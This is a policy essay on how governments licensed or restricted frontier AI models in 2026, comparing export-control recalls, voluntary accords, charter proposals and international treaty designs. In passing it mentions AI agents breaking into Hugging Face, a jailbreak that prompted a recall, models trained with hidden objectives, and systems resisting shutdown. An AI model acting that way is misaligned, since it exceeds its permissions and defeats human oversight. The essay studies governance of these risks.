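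The department first let Anthropic restore access for specific partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a passage from Lutnick that covers the Mythos and Fable models without exceptions.

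### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

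OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected to release it in stages, but not to need approval for each customer. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI said this process should not become the "long-term default."

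On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

No statute required OpenAI to wait, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary. But it had just seen the government force a rival's best models offline. Critics see an implied threat in that and call the arrangement de facto licensing. Kessler more or less confirmed the threat at the July hearing, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path.

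### The framework and the accord

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified but that the White House declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

In September, a coalition of more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by the nonprofits Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the AI review framework. According to Semafor reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials had previewed the framework in August with selected technology companies, which generally did not include smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still secret in mid-October,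 when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration next relied on the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary and gives officials no power to approve a release. It suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the largest developers will again help write the tests.

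Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the FTC's Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should have. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

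On 3 December, members of the force met the six signatories and set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have their independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. The announcement listed no penalty for missing a deadline.

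### Whether officials favored some companies

Officials did treat Anthropic and OpenAI differently in June:

| | Anthropic (Fable 5, Mythos 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | After release | Before release |
| Method | Letter under export law | Request from the White House |
| Who had access at first | No customers | About 20 companies |
| Time until officials cleared a broad release | 18 days | 12 days |

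There is an innocent explanation for much of this. Fable was already in wide use when officials heard about the jailbreak, but OpenAI hadn't launched its model, so it could agree to a slower start. The White House had also been repairing relations with Anthropic since the spring, and it restricted OpenAI only two weeks later.

Other facts look more like favoritism. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, officials let OpenAI keep selling an older model that could do what had alarmed them in Fable. Just Security pointed out that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and whether other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The test results for all three models would help settle the question. Without them, two cases are too few to distinguish favoritism from ordinary differences in circumstances.

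The evidence that officials left out small developers is firmer, but the effect of leaving them out is harder to judge. Few small companies have a model that could match Mythos, so the framework may not apply to most of them yet. But the threshold is secret, so a startup can't tell how close it is. Published guidance sped up device approvals in Stern's study, and newcomers need such guidance more than companies that have already read the draft. Officials have a good reason to hide their test questions, since a developer could train a model to answer them. That reason doesn't justify hiding the steps of the review, the deadlines, or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

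OpenAI and Anthropic also had access to senior officials. Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before the launch. The founder of a small company would probably have more trouble reaching a cabinet secretary.

### What the delays cost

The direct costs were modest by the standards of other industries. If a model stays at the frontier for a year, an 18-day wait takes up 5 percent of that time and a 12-day wait takes up 3 percent. The startup in the earlier comparison would lose about $6 million over 18 days. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more, but they could keep selling older models while they waited.

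The recall also hurt customers. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Companies that had built products on Fable had no warning and no date for its return. Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off in an evening, which gives them a reason to prefer Chinese models or open weights. Nobody has published an estimate of these losses.

The refusal to widen access to Mythos may have mattered more for safety. With access, the organizations on the waiting list would have had more time to repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. But the refusal also kept the model away from 70 more places where somebody could have misused or stolen it. Which effect was larger depends on how secure those organizations were and what they would have fixed, and neither is public.

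### The case for acting and the case against

The administration says its approach is collaborative, contrasting its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it calls President Biden's top-down policy. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." Still, the danger was plausible enough to take seriously. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, as well as some of the building blocks of an attack, though it didn't produce a complete working attack.

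A short delay is easiest to justify when it gives people time to fix their software before attackers can use a new model. The GPT-5.6 preview fits this reasoning fairly well, because approved companies got the model first. By contrast, the order against Fable at first cut off American defenders along with foreign spies. Approving releases also does nothing about models that a company hasn't released, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

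Even some of the administration's critics accept that it may have had to act. Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal Center for American Progress, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Mowshowitz would support a well-designed approval process for the most capable models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

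Critics object to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the United States has had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power." The libertarian Cato Institute similarly argues that because no statute limits government control to the riskiest uses of AI, a president could punish a company whose chatbot he considers "too woke" and call it a safety measure.

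Cato adds that a company can't turn to the courts, because the government doesn't have to publish its reasoning. That isn't always true, since Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases. But Hegseth had to issue a formal determination in that dispute, which gave the judges something to review. OpenAI received a request, which may contain nothing for a judge to strike down.

### What is documented and what people fear

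The public record shows that officials used their leverage. They took two models off the market with a letter, influenced which customers could use a third, and warned that they could do the same again. Michael is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. According to Cato, he has said the government will likely use export controls against a company that does not "cooperate." After the September ruling, he wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. Ferguson's FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore negotiating their voluntary commitments with people who can hurt them in other ways.

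The secrecy and the exclusion of smaller developers from the preview are also documented. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is the most serious evidence of abuse, but it concerns government purchasing, not a model release. The appeals court saw no retaliation in the other designation.

Partisan favoritism in model approvals is still only a fear. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model to help a rival in which his family has invested, or demanding changes to a chatbot's answers as a condition of release. He presents the first two as hypothetical and the third as easy to imagine, and offers no evidence that any of them has happened. That is less reassuring because the process is secret, so officials could have demanded such changes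 without the public knowing.

### What this says about a license with published rules

Critics of licensing can't simply cite 2026 as another example, because how officials acted without rules is weak evidence of how they would act under a licensing law. Developers that year had no published test to pass and no deadline by which officials had to answer, and OpenAI had no formal refusal it could appeal. A licensing law could supply all three. Similarly, politicians' earlier behavior would have been a poor guide to how New York's bank charters worked under fixed terms, which ended the favoritism.

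It is better evidence against vague statutes. The export letter and the supply-chain designation both rested on laws Congress had passed, and the appeals court read the word "manipulate" broadly enough to cover an American company's safety restrictions. A licensing law that let officials refuse any model that posed an unacceptable risk to national security would give them nearly as much discretion as they had in June.

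The events of 2026 also change what licensing should be compared with. Officials could stop a release even without a licensing law, whereas critics in 2023 had assumed that companies would decide for themselves when to release a model. A licensing law with clear tests might therefore reduce officials' discretion, provided that it also limited their older powers, as some of the reforms now before Congress are intended to do. Otherwise, a developer could pass every test, receive its license, and still get a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

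## The case for using licenses to limit corporate power

Some people support licensing because they think AI companies already have too much power. A few companies make the leading models, and they did not need anyone's permission to reach that position. Supporters argue that the concentration critics fear has already happened, and that a license would impose duties on the companies that hold this power. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to accept public terms before doing business.

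A license has two practical advantages over an ordinary rule. The company has to show that it meets the terms, whereas the government normally has to prove a violation. Losing a license is also a much worse threat than a fine. A company worth $1 trillion can pay $1 billion and carry on, but without a license it can't legally operate. The threat becomes less believable once hospitals and banks depend on the company's models, because officials would hesitate to cut them off.

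### Burden of proof and market structure

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose putting the burden of proof on developers. High-risk systems would be unlawful by default. Before deploying one, a developer would have to show a licensing agency that it is secure, accurate, nondiscriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and possible to correct. For example, a job applicant who suspects that screening software discriminated against them now has to build a case, although the company that sells the software holds most of the evidence. Under licensing, the company would have to justify the software before it could be used on applicants.

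This kind of licensing would reduce a company's power over the people its software judges, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to more companies, because large firms can more easily afford to prepare the evidence. A word like "appropriate" also gives the agency a lot of discretion.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) focus more on ownership. They find concentration within several layers of the industry and across them, such as when one company owns both a cloud service and a model that runs on it. In an earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they warned that monopoly could hold back innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

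The opinion article *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* explains two of the older remedies that could apply. Structural separation stops a company from owning businesses that would compete with its own customers. Banks, for example, have long been barred from running commercial businesses because they might lend to their own on better terms. Nondiscrimination rules make a company offer everyone the same service and prices, so Amazon couldn't charge an affiliated AI developer less for computing than it charges that developer's rivals. The article also mentions licensing, as a tool for safety.

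These remedies may matter most for chips and cloud computing. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* later described how DeepSeek had matched or beaten the big American companies with a fraction of their resources. That suggests a newcomer can still break into the market for models, at least if it can get the hardware.

### Jayapal's AI charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, combined licensing with antimonopoly rules in her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that this would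 break the big technology companies' grip on AI and allow more responsible alternatives to emerge.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies and supervise all of them. Every company would need approval again after ten years.

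The provision of Rep. Jayapal's proposal most likely to disperse corporate power would stop a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to divest one or the other. AI companies also couldn't take part in search or social media, or own banks, retailers or drug companies. They couldn't hold stakes in one another or make exclusive bundling deals. Google would apparently have to give up either its Gemini models or both its search engine and its cloud business.

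After such a split, a cloud company would have no model of its own to favor. But there might be fewer strong developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have paid for much of frontier AI with profits from other businesses, partly by investing in Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent developers would have to replace that money.

Congress could require separation without a charter. It passed a law separating commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929, and in 2021 Jayapal introduced a bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. A charter would add a stronger penalty, because the government could revoke it if a company broke the rules.

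### Where the charters would add political discretion

The vote in Congress would add the most discretion. A legislator can vote against a company for any reason, including something its chatbot said, and doesn't have to explain the decision to a court. If a charter took the form of an ordinary law, the president could veto it, as Andrew Jackson did in 1832 when Congress voted to renew the national bank's charter. Unless Congress exempted charters from the Senate's filibuster, 41 of the 100 senators could also block one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections left Democrats with a 56–44 majority in the Senate, so either party could stop a company it disliked.

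Congress could also refuse a charter by doing nothing. If 50 companies were worth more than $1 billion, about five charters would come up for renewal in an average year, and each company would have a strong reason to please whoever controlled the schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic already have lobbyists in Washington, but a company that had just reached $1 billion would probably find it harder to get a vote.

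A legislative vote on AI licenses would be public, unlike the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, and no single official would decide the outcome. People who think AI companies are becoming as powerful as governments may also want elected representatives to consent to them. But New York's legislators also voted on bank charters, and their party gave the charters to its friends.

Other provisions would give the Authority and its inspectors discretion. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release. Jayapal's bill would ban any model that creates a scenario in which AI could escape human control. An official could use a standard that broad to refuse almost any capable model. The bill would also create a "government-controlled kill switch," according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company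 Would Need a Public Charter*. Inspectors could have used one when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but an official could also threaten to switch off a popular chatbot before an election.

The effect of the board seats depends on who chooses the directors. Each company would have a union representative, a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate on its board. On a board of nine, these three couldn't outvote the other six, but they would learn what the company was planning and could object early. Control would be a little more dispersed if unions and nonprofits chose them, but if the administration chose the public-interest advocate, it would have an ally on the board of every AI company.

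The framework would still raise barriers to entry, and in one respect it would raise them more than a license for frontier developers would. Even a small company would need an independent chief safety officer, and its executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. These fixed costs would burden the smallest companies most. Companies would also have to pay for the copyrighted works they train on, which is easier for rich ones. The framework also doesn't define "AI company," so a startup that builds an app on somebody else's model can't tell whether it would need a charter.

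Jayapal could drop the vote in Congress and keep nearly all the antimonopoly provisions. The ban on owning both a cloud service and a model is among the easiest to enforce without much political judgment. Officials would mainly have to find out who owns what, though they would still need to agree on what counts as infrastructure.

### Licensing before a stock offering

In October 2026, an opinion article in Common Dreams called for postponing stock offerings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers until Congress creates a public licensing system. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. The company warned investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

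The article argues that once pension and index funds hold the shares after the sale, tens of millions of households have a financial interest in rapid development, so a proposal to slow down meets much more opposition. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80 percent of it in contracts it couldn't cancel. The proposed license would come with a power to override such contracts and pause training or deployment. Developers would also have to pay for insurance and compensation funds.

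There are precedents for this. Congress has required railroads and electric utilities to get regulators' approval before issuing securities. The SEC, by contrast, can delay an offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

A moratorium would affect competitors unequally, though. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are already public and could keep spending their profits on AI while Anthropic and OpenAI waited for Congress. The proposal would eventually require licenses for the public companies' frontier work too, but a delay meant to last a few months could last years if Congress didn't agree on a law. The article says the proposal must not let an administration extract favors, such as unrestricted military use of a company's models. Preventing this would take more than a warning, because a company waiting to raise $100 billion would be unusually easy to pressure.

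### Conditions on exclusive access and hidden loyalties

Separating companies does little to stop an executive from using AI to seize political power. Other license conditions could address the exclusive access and hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

To limit exclusive access, a license could require a developer to share each new model with outsiders within, say, 60 days of its own executives starting to use it. It could also require records of large internal projects, so that nobody could secretly use thousands of copies of a model for political strategy. The deadline might force a developer to share a model before finishing safety tests. Sharing only with Congress, the courts and a few independent laboratories would reduce that danger. The law should name these recipients, because letting the president choose them would increase his power.

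An audit for hidden loyalties would look for signs that somebody had trained a model to serve them secretly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had only a customer's access and could not see the model's weights or training data, failed. Real plotters would probably hide their work more carefully than researchers setting a test, so the result is only weak evidence that audits would catch them. It is better evidence that auditors need access to the weights and data, which a license could guarantee.

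Congress could require such audits without licensing anyone, but pre-approval has an advantage because a disloyal model could do its damage before an ordinary audit was finished. The audit would also have to cover models built for the government, and the auditor shouldn't answer to the president alone.

### Standards without a license

Some people who want strong regulation still reject licensing. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, writes that the licenses he oversaw made their holders rich and kept out competitors. The FCC expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices in return for their licenses, but the industry turned its economic power into political power and gradually persuaded the agency to weaken or drop such duties. This is a serious warning for anyone who sees a license mainly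 as a way to impose duties, although broadcast licenses are scarce and AI licenses needn't be.

Wheeler also doubts that licensing would work. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that was just a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects people to run open-weight models without a license in the same way. He would keep two parts of Altman's 2023 proposal, an expert agency and enforceable standards, and apply the standards to everyone who offers AI.

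Wheeler's example of a good standard is the Tickle Me Elmo doll, which gave off a weak radio signal and therefore had to meet FCC limits on interference. The FCC regulated the toy's effect on other devices, not how it worked. But a company can't sell such a device in the United States until someone has shown that it complies. For many devices, the manufacturer can do this itself. The example is therefore closer to a license than he suggests, though any manufacturer can get this kind of license by passing a fixed test.

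Under Wheeler's plan, officials couldn't keep new companies out of the market by refusing them licenses. But small developers would still face compliance costs, as large ones would. Wheeler would also have industry help write the standards, so established companies could still shape them to suit their own products.

Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework resembles his plan. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, a federal agency would write the standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing covered models. If a failed audit stopped a release, the auditor would have much the same power as a licensing official.

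### Regulating large companies as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, do more to protect small companies. They would apply the rules to companies that spend a lot on AI, whatever models they make, and suggest an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that between five and ten US companies are at the frontier, and note that a high threshold would spare startups and reduce the pressure toward concentration.

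Some supporters of regulating whole AI companies think a threshold based on a model's training compute would soon miss dangerous models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little computing power in training to fall under California's SB 1047. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Rules for the whole company could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

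A spending threshold leaves officials little discretion over which companies to regulate. A company might try to split its budget among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. The $1 billion threshold probably wouldn't discourage many companies from growing, because compliance would take only a small share of a budget that size.

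The proposal therefore largely avoids the entry-barrier problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the regulated companies would have to do. They say the approach would suit anything from disclosure rules to operating licenses like those for nuclear plants. If Congress chose licenses, small developers would still be exempt, but officials could refuse licenses to the five or ten companies that matter most, or threaten them.

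The exemption also creates a safety risk. A company that trained a leading model as cheaply as DeepSeek reportedly did would probably be exempt, even if that model could help someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest companies. They write that strict limits on who may possess powerful models might then be necessary, but would seriously threaten personal liberty.

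## Licensing bodies proposed by people who fear catastrophe

Ball and Ramakrishnan treat strict limits on powerful models as a last resort. Other people want governments to impose them now, because they expect companies to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that might kill everyone. They usually know the objection that such limits would concentrate power, and they answer it partly by proposing to divide control among several people or countries, and partly by arguing that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. How well dividing control works depends on details such as who can fire an official and whether anyone can appeal.

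### An independent commission

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a US licensing agency modeled on the SEC. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wants Congress to build the agency from the government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and would prefer to move it out of the Commerce Department. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, and the Senate would confirm them. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. On a commission of five, the president's party could still hold three seats. The other two commissioners could then object in public but couldn't block a decision.

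ControlAI doesn't specify when a president could fire a commissioner. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let presidents remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

The agency would issue three kinds of license. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps). Data centers would need another if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need the third, and would have to declare what each product is for. This license would probably affect the most companies, though approval would be automatic for products much like ones the agency had already licensed.

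A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. ControlAI's plan has no special appeals process for such orders and no expiry date for the powers. American courts can usually still review an agency's decisions, but that may take months. Some of the proposed bans also leave a lot to officials' judgment. For example, most AI agents use outside networks, and the agency could forbid even authorized use if it considered the extent unsafe.

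The regulated companies would fund the agency through fees, which could protect it from budget cuts but make it depend on the industry. For Britain, ControlAI proposes an independent regulator under the science ministry, where a minister would presumably have more influence over it.

### One international laboratory or several

ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), starts with national rules that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rival countries from breaking the rules, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build AI that people can control. To address the fear of concentrated power, ControlAI proposes that countries agree on these measures together, instead of one country imposing them on the rest.

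All frontier development would go through a single international entity. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written for ControlAI, had already proposed a similar arrangement, with a worldwide cap on the computing power used in training and a multinational consortium exempt from it. The only exempt laboratory is in effect the only licensee, so Buterin's objection that such a consortium could become a world government applies here too. If nobody knows how to control the AI, the laboratory might also lose control of it as easily as a company would. Its main safety advantage is that it would be freer to go slowly.

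Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, suggested in 2023 that several nonprofit laboratories under democratic oversight should develop defenses against dangerous AI, so that the failure or takeover of one wouldn't leave everyone else defenseless. This is the case in the earlier model of capture where plotters need a majority. The protection would be much weaker if the laboratories used the same AI model, because a hidden loyalty in one copy would be in all of them.

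The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes five bodies. A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory would do research, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. Separating these roles would keep the laboratory from judging its own safety, but the same few governments could still dominate all five bodies.

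International plans also depend on enforcement within each country. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making." *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* uses China's regulation of technology, finance and energy to argue that domestic politics can make this kind of enforcement fail.

### Licenses enforced by chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting AI hardware in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap the total computing behind any AI's output at 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used at the time, and also cap the speed at which an AI runs. A new agency would probably issue tiered licenses for systems below the caps. Developers in the lowest tier would only have to notify the agency, while those in the highest would have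 to give numerical safety guarantees before starting work. Narrow, weak or passive systems would face lighter rules and less liability.

Modern chips can enforce some of this themselves. A "governor" could permit a chip to do a small amount of computing, then require new permission to continue. It could turn off a model by withholding the next permission. This is a much stronger power than an ordinary license gives. ABC could keep broadcasting while it fought the FCC in court, but a developer whose chips stopped could lose its whole business the same day. This kind of permission could also single out one company, unlike the signatures in Buterin's hardware pause, which would work on every machine.

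Aguirre says the company that sells the chips would be the governor by default, which would give Nvidia power over its customers. Alternatively, the chips could require signatures from several governors, so that no single governor could keep a model running alone. He would also limit oversight to measuring how the chips operate, without access to anyone's data or models.

He admits that within a country his plan looks a lot like nationalizing computation, but he thinks it is far safer than a merger between the government and the leading AI companies. He has a point, since a government that controls only the chips can stop other people's AI but doesn't automatically have a powerful AI of its own. But if the caps didn't apply to its own computers, the government could cut everyone else off and keep the strongest models to itself.

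### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. It would appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the director-general at any time. The director-general would run a technical body that tracked chips and monitored research, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

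The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no approval. A French company training a medium-sized model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. France could recommend changes to the treaty, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

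Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They dislike the ban but think the limits on computing would soon fail without it, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds every year. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, without monitoring. After three years of such progress, a single chip could do what takes 16 today, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. One reader of *A Narrow Path* saw the same weakness in that plan, since monitoring large data centers does little to stop people from developing better algorithms.

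The draft limits some of these powers. Inspectors could make at most 20 surprise visits to suspected sites in a country each year, unless the Council changed the number. If the director-general tightened a threshold in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

### A pause until an agency exists

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence in the US. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it that month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects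 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The sponsors present the bill as a way to disperse power. Sanders said that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs," according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the agency's power would depend heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The definition in the sponsors' summary includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agency might therefore have to start by deciding whether a product already on sale was illegal.

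Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria from the bill, such as whether a system can speed up AI research or keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Officials could test for these more easily, but some existing models might still meet them.

| | ControlAI's US agency | Aguirre's plan | MIRI treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commissioners from both parties and an expert board | Probably a new agency | The United States and China | A cabinet-level agency |
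| Selection and removal | President nominates and Senate confirms; removal unspecified | Unspecified | Council appoints and can recall the director-general | Unspecified in the summary |
| Main powers | Three licenses, shutdown orders | Tiered licenses, limits on computing | Ban on large training runs, approval of medium ones, inspections | Ban, review of models, destruction of superintelligence |
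| What faces few or no limits | Products similar to licensed ones | Weak, narrow or passive AI | Training below 10²² operations | Unspecified in the summary |
| Review of the body | Unspecified | Unspecified | By the Council, with a conference every three years | Unspecified in the summary |
| End | No date | No date | No date; countries may withdraw | Pause ends once the agency has rules; ban is permanent |

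### Who checks the enforcers

The most powerful countries would largely police themselves under the MIRI treaty. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would instead rely on spying on the other and threatening to end the agreement. This might be enough between two countries that can hurt each other, but weaker countries have no such protection. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, any member could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, airstrikes. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and couldn't keep any territory it seized. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if that also requires consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

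A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still face attack if it worked on superintelligence.

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving every participating country, and an international body, the means to halt dangerous AI anywhere. This makes it harder for any one government to dominate, but it increases the risk that somebody will halt useful work for selfish reasons. If each of 30 countries independently had a 2 percent chance of misusing this power in a given year, the chance of at least one misusing it would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent.

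Officials could also use inspections against their critics. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists in fields close to the banned research, track where they work, and place auditors in certain organizations. A scientist who thought the ban rested on a mistake might need to do some of the forbidden research to prove it. The draft lets a scientist's own government supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would do little to protect a scientist whom that government wants to silence. The draft also promises protection and asylum to whistleblowers, but mainly to those who report forbidden AI work. People who report abuses by inspectors would need the same protection.

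Several of the designs create emergency powers with no end date. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill lasts until officials finish their work. A president could prolong it by never nominating anyone to run the agency, or end it quickly with weak rules. Sanders also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers that would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. In England, by contrast, press licensing ended when Parliament declined to renew it.

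People who fear extinction have a reason to avoid automatic expiry, because one missed vote could restart the AI race. A law could reduce both this danger and the danger of concentrated power by keeping its general limits in force while letting orders against particular companies expire quickly. The 30-day rule in the MIRI draft is a version of this, though it applies to thresholds rather than individual companies.

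### Licensing some developers or prohibiting everyone

A general prohibition gives officials fewer chances to grant favors than a licensing system does. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, officials can't reward a friendly company with permission to train one. Compliance with a size limit is also easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, which leaves less room to argue about a particular company's case.

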